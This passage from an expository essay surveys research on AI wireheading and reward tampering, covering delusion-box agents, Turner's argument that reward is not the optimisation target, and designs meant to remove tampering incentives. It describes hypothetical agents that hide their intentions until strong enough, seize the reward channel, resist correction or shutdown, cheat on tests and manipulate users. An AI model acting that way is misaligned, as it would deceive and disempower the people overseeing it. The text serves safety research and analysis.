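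The simpleton matters because it guarantees that losing the original code means losing all the reward. If the environment could instead install a program that kept the box showing 1, the reward agent would have no reason to resist. It protects its own code only as far as its supply of reward depends on that code.

A learning agent might also judge danger badly. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever it tries a certain action. After enough of this, the agent never tries that action again, even if it has since become harmless. By contrast, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the longer AIXI survives, the less likely it thinks it is to die on its current course of action. Its estimate tends to zero whatever the true risk, though it may still expect to die if it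 does something different. An agent like this could refuse harmless new actions while neglecting a real threat that has not yet struck.

The same work shows that a reward maximiser does not always try to survive. Death in this model ends the agent's observations, which is equivalent in its calculations to receiving a reward of 0 for ever. Martin and colleagues proved that AIμ avoids certain immediate death if rewards are never negative, but seeks it if they are all negative. Ring and Orseau's rewards run from 0 to 1, so their agent does better by surviving. If every possible reward were negative, even the best setting of the delusion box would be worse than death. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent does, but here it can make an agent that avoids death seek it.

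### Guarding the channel

Niven's current addict starved in his armchair, and one might expect a wireheaded machine to be just as helpless. Hutter considered whether AIXI would "take drugs", that is, hack its reward system. He thought it probably would not, because doing so would kill it and lose it its long-term reward, but he referred readers to Ring and Orseau for another view.

Ring and Orseau's reward agent can avoid this problem because it alters only the number that represents its reward. It can still reason and receive information about the world, unlike a human drug user whose judgement suffers. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are more like the drug user, because they have to replace their observations and so lose that information. The reward agent will treat starvation as a long run of missing rewards and plan to avoid it as it would any other loss. The danger Hutter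 raises therefore gives it a reason to hack the reward system carefully and make sure that nobody undoes the change.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops this into a warning about advanced AI. It begins with the example of a bear cub trained with fish. The training works while the cub is small, but an adult grizzly can just take the fish. An AI that had no chance to tamper with its reward during training could later notice that every past success came with a high value in the memory location that stores its reward. If it then got access to that location, it could conclude that writing a high value there would be at least as good as completing any task, and better whenever the task was difficult.

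According to this argument, an AI that maximises reward over the whole future has to prevent people from switching it off or repairing the reward channel. It also needs electricity and spare parts indefinitely, and securing these could mean controlling much of the economy. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) likewise suggests that stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. Since people would probably intervene if they discovered the plan, the AI should hide its intentions until it is strong enough to succeed. Until then, it might do its assigned work well only to avoid suspicion.

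A simple calculation gives some support to the prediction that such an AI would wait. Suppose it receives an average reward of r by honest work, and an attempt to seize the channel would bring 1 at every future step if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The attempt is worth making only if its probability of success is higher than r. An AI that receives 0.9 would therefore do better to keep working until its chance of success exceeded 90%. Generous rewards and a credible threat of shutdown could thus keep it honest, but only while that chance remained too low.

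Protecting the channel does not always require taking over the world. Ring and Orseau mention hiding and negotiating, as well as eliminating threats, as ways their goal-seeking agent might make itself safe enough to use the box. A reward agent could presumably do the same. Its choice would depend on what it could do without being stopped and how risky each option was, so the mathematics of the delusion box does not determine which it would choose.

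The takeover scenario also assumes an agent that adds up reward until the end of time. Ring and Orseau's reward agent counts reward over only a fixed number of future steps, and if that number is small, next year's electricity supply does not affect the reward it counts. Such an agent would still use a delusion box within reach, but would have little reason to defend it for long.

### What the argument takes for granted

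Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" rather than "theorems", and support them with "arguments" rather than "proofs". Hibbard agrees that the arguments about the delusion box are not complete proofs, although they are written formally. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a proof of a similar claim, for an agent with an action called REWIRE that fixes every future reward at a maximum value. The proof shows that choosing REWIRE yields more reward than any course of action without tampering. But it assumes that this maximum is greater than any reward the agent could earn legitimately, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption.

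More rigour would not remove the main assumption that the agent's utility is the reward it observes. AIXI has this assumption built in. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's original form represents only agents that maximise an external reward signal, and that modelling other agents requires a more general version. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that starts out unsure what its reward refers to. Other researchers deny that training a system with reward produces an agent that values reward.

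The case for wireheading is very strong for an agent that values the reward signal itself and can foresee how to control it. Aslanides calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reinforcement learner to do. Because the argument depends so much on how the agent is defined, it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build such an agent.

Whether an agent has a reason to corrupt its reward signal depends on its utility function. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all rational systems will protect their utility measurement systems from corruption, which seems at first to contradict this section's view. An agent whose utility depends on the number of real diamonds in the goal area has a reason to keep fake ones out of its camera's view. But AIXI's utility is the reward it receives, whatever produced it, so a faked reward is as good as any other.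 If its designers tried to restore the original reward function, AIXI would have a reason to stop them.

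## The view that reward trains an agent without becoming its goal

AIXI's goal is reward because Hutter wrote reward into the formula that picks its actions. Most current systems work differently. A training algorithm uses reward to decide how to adjust a neural network over many episodes, and the finished network then typically acts without receiving any reward. Whether such a network has reward as its goal depends on what it learned in training, not on the definition of reinforcement learning.

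Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, made this argument in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook, which describes reinforcement learning as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner thinks sentences like this lead people, including experts, to assume that a trained agent will try to get reward. He believed this himself even after writing a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

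Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as the thought that the friends are fun, the thought that the shop is nearby, and the decision to bite a slice when it is close to the mouth. None of these is about reward. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought, and the person might in time come to want reward for its own sake. Turner agrees that this second process leads towards wireheading but denies that it is what usually happens.

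Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In the example, the agent would take the reward and go without the pizza. The definition concerns only what the agent chooses, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward. Turner concedes in a footnote that most people would probably choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He considers humans the best remaining evidence that a learning agent can value reward itself.

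### The policy-gradient update

A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods. Model-free means that the algorithm does not use a model of the environment to predict what actions will lead to. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they turned out well. REINFORCE, from 1992, is the basic version, and PPO is a later refinement that developers have used to train language models. The basic rule is:

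change in θ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, α is the step size, R is the reward that followed the action, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. The last term is the direction to move θ to raise the log-probability of a, the action the agent just took in situation s. A reward above the baseline makes the action more likely next time, and a reward below it makes the action less likely.

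Suppose a robot either puts a can in the bin or leaves it on the floor, and at first does each half the time. Binning the can earns a reward of 1, leaving it earns 0, and the baseline is 0.5. The policy has a score for each action, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, giving actions with higher scores higher probabilities. With a step size of 0.1, binning one can raises the score for binning by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 and lowers the other score by the same amount. The probability of binning rises from 50% to about 51.2%.

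The reward affected only how far and in which direction the scores moved. The robot did not observe the reward, and the rule does not require the robot to represent it. Turner therefore suggests replacing the word "reward", which has pleasant associations, with "cognition-updater". He imagines a person who presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot throws away trash. The robot's computations at those moments are mostly about trash, so the button strengthens those computations. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because doing so would only strengthen its tendency to press the button.

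The essay originally said reward reinforces the computations that come before it. Turner withdrew this as a general description in November 2022, because reward can do more than strengthen what is already there. He now says reward shapes the network by making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This leaves more room for wireheading than the first version, since an update may help create a tendency the agent did not already have.

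### An action nobody has tried

The update rule adjusts the probability of actions that the agent has actually taken. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1 per episode and tampering with the reward channel would earn 10, but the policy tampers only once in a million episodes. The chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 episodes is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

That is about 1%. In the other 99% of training runs of this length, the reward of 10 never enters an update, so raising it to 1,000 would make no difference.

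Longer runs are riskier. Over a million episodes, the chance of at least one tampering attempt is about 63%. If the agent has only these two actions, the step size is 0.1 and the baseline stays at 1, a single success raises the probability of tampering from one in a million to about six in a million. Tampering is still rare at that point, but the next success comes sooner, and after eight successes the agent tampers more than half the time. Reaching eight takes about 1.2 million episodes on average, a million of them before the first success.

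Theorems guarantee that some algorithms will eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner argues that this does not make tampering inevitable, because the theorems' conditions do not hold in the real world. One such algorithm, value iteration, estimates the value of every situation and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead there. It would send an agent to the far side of the world if an extremely rewarding drug existed there. A real agent cannot explore every situation, and it would soon destroy itself if it tried every action at least once.

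*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), by the research group Geodesic, shows how sampling affects whether training reinforces a rare action. In its model, the exact policy gradient changes each action's score in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Tampering in the example above would therefore get a push of about 9 × 1/1,000,000 at every step. That push is tiny but never zero, and in this model the exact method always reaches the highest reward eventually. Actual training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so a very rare action usually gets no push.

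Geodesic also simulated a choice between honest attempts, which succeed on 80% of tasks, and a hack that always earns the reward. When both start equally likely, the policy trained with the exact method ends up hacking. When the hack starts rare, the policy first learns to work honestly and switches to the hack only if training continues long enough. With small samples, the policy hacks in some runs even from a favourable start, because it happened to try the hack early. The exploration argument is therefore strongest for short training runs and for tampering that is hard to find by chance, such as a long sequence of exact steps.

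### What reward selects for

Turner argues that although training keeps whatever earns the most reward, it need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that want it. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes with it. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things.

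Experiments on small agents support the second point. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them to find a second object. They then put the agents in mazes containing two objects, often ones the agents had never seen, and recorded which object they reached first. Training had not constrained these choices, but they were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Agents tended to choose objects that shared features with their training goal, and shape usually influenced the choice more than colour.

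Agents trained first on one object and then on another also continued to favour features of the first, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more highly and learned less about the second object's new features. Since early goals can hold back later ones, an agent that learns to care about trash before it learns anything about reward might go on caring mainly about trash. But Brown and Young's agents could choose only between coloured shapes. They could not get the reward without choosing an object, so the experiment did not test for Turner's reward optimizers.

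A language model can also contain several complete ways of behaving, from which training selects one. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, trained on transcripts of two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The model at first answered as each of them about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions, without rewarding either name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the two sets differed only in their labels. Training on B questions selected Bob instead.

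Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised mixture of fixed policies, training drives the share of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward towards zero. If two policies tie for the maximum, the one that starts with the larger share keeps growing relative to the other. Geodesic applies the same mathematics to motives. A model that completes coding tasks to help the user may earn the same reward as one that completes them to get a high score. The reward then cannot separate them, and the motive that was more common at the start tends to prevail.

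This supports Turner's claim that reward does not determine an agent's goal, but not his expectation that the goal will be something other than reward, because a reward-seeking motive with an early advantage would also keep it.

### Why an agent might refuse to tamper

Turner's second main argument is about agents that already have goals and can foresee the effects of tampering. A robot that cares about putting trash away can predict that pressing its own reward button would make it care about the button and stop putting trash away. That outcome is bad by its present goals, so it doesn't press the button. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal other than reward. Turner thinks it explains why most people do not wirehead. Smart's readers reason similarly when they are dismayed at the thought of becoming contented electrode operators tomorrow.

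Such an agent might seize the reward channel anyway. Turner cites Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent changes to its values that it does not endorse. Pope regards this as seeking power, not reward. The people trying to correct the agent might struggle to distinguish it from Ring and Orseau's reward agent, which protects its channel to keep the reward coming.

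The argument also requires the agent to develop other goals before it first presses the button. A robot that bumped into the button while exploring, before it had other goals, would learn to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can understand what pressing it would do. Safety therefore depends on the designers' precautions as well as on how reinforcement learning works.

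Critics of the essay object that an agent can refuse to tamper with its reward and still have bad goals. They also doubt that training would favour other goals over reward. If training favours simple rules, "make these bits of the input large" is far simpler than any rule that captures what people want. But how simple a rule is for a network depends on the concepts the network already has. Turner suggests that an animal that already runs from wolves can easily learn, after a bear frightens it, to run from large furry animals in general. By the same reasoning, a network with no concept of its reward input would not easily learn a rule about that input. This reply fails if the network has the concept before reinforcement learning begins.

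### Agents that plan

An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, like the one in Aslanides's maze, can work out that tampering brings a reward of 10 without having tried it, provided its model of the world includes the reward channel. It can then tamper at the first opportunity. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, unless its reward never varied. But he replies that AIXI maximises reward explicitly and that, as far as he knows, no real system trained by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI as a limit.

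Many real systems combine planning with trained habits. AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess, has a network that estimates how good a position is and a search that uses these estimates to explore moves. Turner suspects that whether such a system optimizes reward depends on how much of its computation comes from search, and he does not expect it to when the search relies on a trained network's estimates. His critics answer that the search corrects the network, because given enough time it reaches actual wins and losses. Such programs do give up pieces or territory when ahead to make a win safer, so they evidently don't keep capturing pieces out of habit merely because captures accompanied wins in training.

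AlphaZero does pursue the reward its designers specified, as the critics say, but it searches only board positions. Its model does not include the computer's memory or a programmer, so even unlimited search would never find a move that tampers with the score. A planner can wirehead only if its model also includes the machinery that delivers its reward.

Restricting the essay to model-free training does not fully avoid the problem, because such training can produce a policy that adapts to reward on its own. Suppose a network must choose repeatedly between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network trained to pull the left lever keeps pulling it after the designers move the reward to the right one. If the network also has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, training can teach it to try the other lever after several failures, with no further change to its parameters.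 Evolution is a larger example, since it does not plan but produced people who do.

The network with a memory is clearly using reward as information. We cannot tell whether it prefers reward to its task, because its whole task is to find the lever that gives reward. To apply Turner's definition, somebody would have to give it a choice in which doing the task and getting reward require different actions.

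### Habits that carry over to new situations

A policy can also reach an untried action by generalising. An agent that has exploited small flaws in a hundred scoring programs may look for one in a program it has never seen. The one-in-a-million figure in the tampering example can therefore change before the first attempt, because training on other tasks updates the same network.

*Physics of RL* (2026) models when this would happen. It divides a model's attempts into those in which it reasons about getting reward and those in which it just does the task. Each approach has a starting skill, a rate of improvement and a degree of transfer to other tasks. If reasoning about reward has the higher starting skill and transfers at least as well, then adding more varied tasks favours it. With enough variety, even a model that very rarely reasons about reward at first will end up doing so most of the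 time. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more variety is needed, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

Turner anticipated something like this in 2022, noting that training on mazes and on sonnets might both reinforce thinking about reward, while each reinforces specialised skills only for its own task. But he added that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. A commenter on *Physics of RL* makes the related point that if an agent needs the specialised skill anyway to get the reward, learning to think about reward as well may not be worth the added burden. The model leaves out such burdens, and it also assumes that improving at a task in one way doesn't improve the other. Its prediction about variety is worth testing, but so far it rests only on the model's assumptions.

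The model's reward-seekers are also a broader group than wireheaders. An AI counts as a reward-seeker if it habitually reasons about wanting reward, whether it thinks about what the grader would like or about a number in memory. Some reward-seekers might behave well.

Another objection is that researchers also select among algorithms. Even if a particular algorithm tends to produce agents that miss out on reward, researchers keep the algorithms whose agents earn the most. Over many years this could yield methods whose agents pursue reward. Turner's answer about evolution applies here too, because selecting for a result does not guarantee an agent that wants it. Researchers also measure reward on tasks where the reward channel is supposed to work. If an agent rewrote its own score, they would normally treat it as a bug and discard the result. Their selection therefore favours competence at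 the tasks, and favours tampering only when they fail to notice it.

### Models that have read about reward

In 2022 Turner considered the possibility that an agent early in training might think "putting this trash away will lead to reward" and have that thought reinforced. He compared this to training the agent in a blue room. Nobody expects the agent to think "putting this trash away will lead to the wall being blue" and so come to want blue walls, and he saw no more reason to expect the thought about reward.

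That reply works for a robot whose network starts out knowing nothing. But a large language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text, including text about rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat. It can therefore think about reward from the first episode. Turner said in the 2022 essay that he had not yet analysed this case. He later added a note saying that he had not understood what pretraining would make possible, and that training on human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts".

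This is the most damaging objection because it uses Turner's own account of learning. If reinforcement strengthens the thoughts that lead to success, and some of a model's successful attempts begin with thoughts about what the grader will reward, reinforcement will strengthen those thoughts too. How often this happens is an empirical question.

### Three claims and a prediction

By late 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for instance by writing out a test's expected answers instead of the program the test was meant to check. People asked Turner whether this meant that reward was the goal after all. In a reply published that December, he admits that he almost concluded the essay was partly wrong and drafted a post saying so. He then decided that the cheating was specification gaming, whereas the essay was about agents that pursue the reward signal for its own sake.

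He divides the essay into three claims. The first is that reward is not by definition an agent's goal. The second is that reward functions, in realistic settings, do not represent goals. He maintains both, and says they would be true even if somebody trained a reward optimizer. The third claim is empirical: systems trained with reinforcement learning will not primarily optimize the reward signal. He thinks the evidence so far supports it, citing an Anthropic experiment in which models very rarely rewrote their reward function.

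But Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. First, pretrained models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and may act it out once they see themselves as clever AIs. Second, giving a language model a chosen priority looks much easier than he had expected, so a developer who wanted a reward optimizer could probably instruct or train a model to be one. Third, models learn what reward is before reinforcement learning starts, so he has dropped his earlier argument that reward-seeking could hardly become a system's main goal because the system would learn about reward too late.

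The first claim is the most secure, though some of the dispute over it may be about wording. *Reward is not the optimization target* now includes Turner's account of a disagreement with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who had told a workshop that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. A commenter suggested that Bengio meant only that training searches for a policy with high reward, which is compatible with Turner's view. Turner replied that Bengio had been talking about how trained policies would behave outside training, and had later seemed to back down.

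Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he has published the conditions under which he would be wrong. A peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication would have to describe a system that meets all three:

- Given a clear choice, it takes a higher reward signal without the task over the task without a higher signal more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
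- It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or a stored value, or by deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The third condition makes the prediction narrower than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. A model that always wrote what it expected the grader to like, whatever the user needed, could choose reward over the task without touching the reward function. Turner counts choosing actions because they maximise reward as reward optimization, even without tampering, and he says nobody knows how to test for it reliably. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be speaking loosely, imitating text about AI, using reward as a means to another goal, or valuing reward for its own sake.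 OpenAI has tried to separate the effect of a grader's preferences from other influences by training models on invented facts about both.

Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the 2022 essay, thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely and gives cheating on programming tests as a real example. He considers this consistent with the essay's central point, since a model may learn to seek reward even though training on reward doesn't make this true by definition. Other critics doubt that the difference between such reward-seeking and literal reward optimization matters much, because a deployed model often has no reward signal to overwrite. The difference would matter more for a system that keeps learning while in use and whose developers have to decide how heavily to guard the reward channel.

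Turner's second prediction is about where any reward optimizer's motive would come from. To disprove it, researchers would have to meet the first three conditions and also show that the model was not just acting out what it had read about AI. They could show this by repeating the result with a model whose pretraining text never mentioned AI, by reliably removing the model's stereotypes of misbehaving AIs and finding that the behaviour persisted, or by tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

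## The view that an agent can be built to value the world, not the signal

Turner's trash-collecting robot leaves its reward button alone because it judges the results of pressing the button by its current goals. Turner was describing what training might happen to produce. Other researchers have tried to design agents that judge every plan by their current goals, so that even a very capable agent would have no reason to wirehead.

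*Embedded Agency* explains the idea with a reward-issuing box inside the agent. Before acting, the agent runs the predicted outcome of each plan through the box and chooses the plan that scores best. The box scores a plan to break into it like any other plan. If the box gives points for clean offices, a future with a hacked box and a dirty office scores badly. An agent that sought high output from the box, by contrast, would have a reason to break in.

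In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey called agents that choose in this way observation-utility maximisers. They have a utility function, a rule that scores how good each possible outcome is. Such agents have no motive to rewrite the rule, but they still have a motive to feed it false observations, which is why Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

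Hibbard proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from all its past actions and observations. It then applies its utility function to the state of the world that the model infers, rather than to the observations themselves. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which were out of sight while he was writing. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and so judged that they were reasonably happy. A faked view of happy dogs would not help him, because he wants the dogs to be well and the fake would leave him knowing less about how they were.

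He also built two small mathematical examples. In the simpler one, the environment contains a variable that is either true or false. It takes a random new value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent scores 1 whenever it has correctly guessed the variable's next value. It can also overwrite its own observation of the variable with anything it likes, which serves as a delusion box. An agent that keeps watching can be certain of three values out of four and has to guess the fourth:

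average utility with honest observations = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

average utility with faked observations = 0.5

An agent that fakes its observations loses track of the real variable, so each guess is no better than a coin toss. If the utility function had compared the guess with the observation instead of with the real variable, the agent could have scored 1 at every step by making the two match.

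The agent avoids the delusion box here because it needs information. Hibbard points out that this reason does not apply in a fully predictable environment, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe and would neither gain nor lose by deluding itself. He also acknowledges that two examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

Hibbard proved that an agent will not rewrite its utility function to make delusion attractive, provided that it changes itself only for a strict improvement and that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program. The agent evaluates the rewrite with its current utility function, by which the rewrite brings no gain. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard compares this to his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He can predict that as an addict he would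 stop valuing his health and his wife, which he values now.

Specifying what the agent should value is harder, because a designer cannot write a utility function in terms of a model the agent has not learned yet. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification, such as a person's name, address and photographs, to match to some structure in its model. He assumes that an algorithm for this matching exists, and accepts that a specification may match nothing. His 2013 note adds that an agent with an inaccurate model would have simpler problems than wireheading, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself. But an agent with an accurate model of the world could still attach its utility to the wrong part of that model.

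The wrong part might even be the reward sensor, which is part of the world just as the dogs are. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, construct a utility function that depends on the state of the world, as Hibbard recommends, but gives its highest value to states in which the sensor is stuck at the maximum. An agent with this function would wirehead. The design therefore works only if someone makes sure that the utility function ignores the condition of the agent's sensors.

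### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues apply similar reasoning to reinforcement learning, in a design they call current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function). They trace it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. At time k, the agent compares plans by the rewards it predicts from the next step until the end of the episode, step m:

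standard agent: maximise the sum of R(S_t ; Θ_t) for t = k+1 to m

current-RF agent: maximise the sum of R(S_t ; Θ_k) for t = k+1 to m

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier formulas for observed and intended reward. The standard agent scores each future state with the settings it will have by then, while the current-RF agent scores every future state with its current settings, Θ_k.

The board of rocks and diamonds illustrates the difference. Suppose the weights start out correct, at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and the agent can reach one diamond and three rocks. Under one plan, the agent keeps the diamond in the goal area for ten steps. Under another, it spends the first two steps changing the rock weight to +1, then keeps the three rocks in the goal area for the remaining eight.

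| Plan | Score by the later function | Score by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the diamond | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Change the weight, then collect three rocks | 8 × 3 = 24 | 8 × (−3) = −24 |

The standard agent changes the weight and collects the rocks. The current-RF agent can predict the same future, including the 24 points it would receive, but it scores that future as −24, so it collects the diamond.

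To make this calculation, the agent must apply the reward function to states it has only imagined. A standard reinforcement learner cannot do so, because it receives a reward only after reaching a state. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this ability "query access" in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They tested it on a similar board, where the standard learner soon learned to earn more reward by tampering. The current-RF agent did not tamper, so it received less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds.

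Their agent learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds it could collect, and maximised whichever the current reward function specified. This works when the designer knows in advance that only rocks and diamonds can matter. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter think that most algorithms that plan with a model could become current-RF optimisers fairly easily, but that model-free algorithms may be harder to convert.

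### Why the motive disappears

Everitt and colleagues show where the motive went with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from the agent's actions, through whatever those actions affect, to the rewards that it is trying to maximise. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its actions to one of its rewards. The standard agent has two such paths:

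action → rocks and diamonds → reward

action → weights → reward

The designer wants the agent to use the first path, and using the second is tampering. For the current-RF agent, later weights have no arrow to the reward, because the agent scores everything with the present weights. The present weights do affect the score, but the agent cannot change them because they were in place before it chose its action. However intelligent the agent is, it gains nothing directly from changing the later weights.

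Encryption and other barriers around the reward function leave the agent's motive to tamper with it in place, and a capable enough agent may get past them. A diagram can rule out such a motive but can't establish one, because the agent may have no reason to use a path that appears in the diagram.

### Resisting correction

The current-RF agent may still have an indirect reason to care about its later weights. They determine what it will do later, and so what happens to the rocks and diamonds:

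action → later weights → later actions → rocks and diamonds → reward by the present weights

In the original game, the weights start out favouring rocks. A current-RF agent that foresees the user's correction will avoid the user, because its present weights give a very low value to a future in which it collects diamonds. It also leaves the weights alone and spends the game collecting rocks. The design prevents tampering, but it also makes the agent protect the mistaken weights from correction.

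Whether an agent tries to shape the behaviour of the people who set and enforce its goals depends on how it predicts its own future behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding from this literature that an agent will treat those people as one more part of the environment to shape. Everitt and colleagues describe a second kind of current-RF agent, which plans as if its present self would choose all its later actions. It doesn't expect a change in the weights to affect what it does, so it has no reason to seek or prevent one. In the game, it sets out to collect rocks, makes no detour around the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds from then on.

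*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) draws a related distinction among agents that can modify themselves. It calls an agent "hedonistic" if it judges the future by the utility function it will have then. A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present utility function and accounts for how modifications will change its behaviour. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present function but plans as if it could not be modified. The realistic agent resists correction, while the ignorant agent accepts it but, for the same reason, would do nothing to stop an accident or an intruder from damaging its goals. Designers therefore have to weigh the risk of a mistake in the original reward function against the risk of later damage to it.

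The agent that accepts correction can also waste effort, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and then clearing them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues consider two designs that plan for the correction instead. In the first, direct learning, the agent treats the user's actions as evidence about the intended reward function, which is fixed but unknown to the agent. If this agent trusts the user, it goes to the user straight away, because better information will help it score well by the intended function.

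Direct learning requires the designer to specify how the user's behaviour depends on what the user wants. The agent cannot learn this from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. An agent that seeks information may also get it by unacceptable means, such as interrogating the user by force. People's wishes can also change. *Embedded Agency* describes a hypothetical drug that makes people want only the drug, which an agent could give them to make them easier to satisfy.

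In the second design, the agent pursues the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. In the game, the agent can predict that the user would then have set the weights to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It gains nothing by manipulating the user, because this reward function depends only on what would have happened under the harmless policy. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy, including one prompted by the agent's own bad behaviour.

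Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn its reward function in one of these two ways but be indifferent to changes in the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch it off, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

All these results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the reward function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. For the agents that foresee changes, the argument also assumes that the reward function carries no other useful information. Otherwise such an agent might tamper just to see how the user reacted.

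### Tampering with what the reward function sees

Current-RF optimisation does not stop the agent from taping pictures of diamonds to its camera, because the current reward function also scores the faked view highly.

One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, not just its latest observation. On the board with the fake diamonds, the agent could be rewarded only if it moves one step up, then one step right, and stops, which is the best honest solution. A reward function of this kind exists for any task that some fixed policy can reliably perform. But a designer who already knew the right policy could program it directly, without reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues admit that the solution may be impractical. A useful function would have to reward success however the agent achieved it, without also rewarding faked evidence.

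The other remedy, Hibbard's, bases reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, which in this game can include where the real diamonds are. The agent saw the board before it put anything on the lens, and it can clear the lens later, so it has reason to keep track of the real diamonds if its model is to be accurate. Adding fakes changes the agent's view without changing its beliefs about the real diamonds, so it brings no reward.

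This gives the agent's beliefs the role that the reward weights had before. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, and stores this as the pair (0.9, 0.1). A different model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the model changed and the reward function did not, the agent would start to pursue the opposite of its old goal. As with the weights, an agent that foresees such a change may therefore protect its model, while one that ignores it has no reason to interfere.

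The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs. If those beliefs are the internal state of a large neural network, someone has to find out which patterns of numbers represent real diamonds. If the reward function misreads some patterns, the agent may be able to earn reward by entering those states. Everitt and colleagues argue that the beliefs are interpretable at least in principle, because the agent has no incentive to scramble them, but they leave the question of how hard such reward functions are to design or train to future experiments.

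### Reward as evidence about a utility function

Designers may find it much easier to reward good results than to write down a utility function. Dewey's proposal allowed for this by giving the agent many candidate utility functions, each with a probability that the agent revises as it learns more. The agent scores a possible future using the probabilities it would hold if that future came about. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone delivering you a sandwich, which can fly to either your home or your workplace.

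Using later probabilities can give the drone a new incentive to manipulate what it learns. Suppose your home is closer, and a message saying that you are there would make the drone favour the utility function on which home is the right destination. The drone could make its job easier by sending that message itself, unless its learning rule discounts messages it has sent. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies when agents that learn their values face problems of this kind, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids them.

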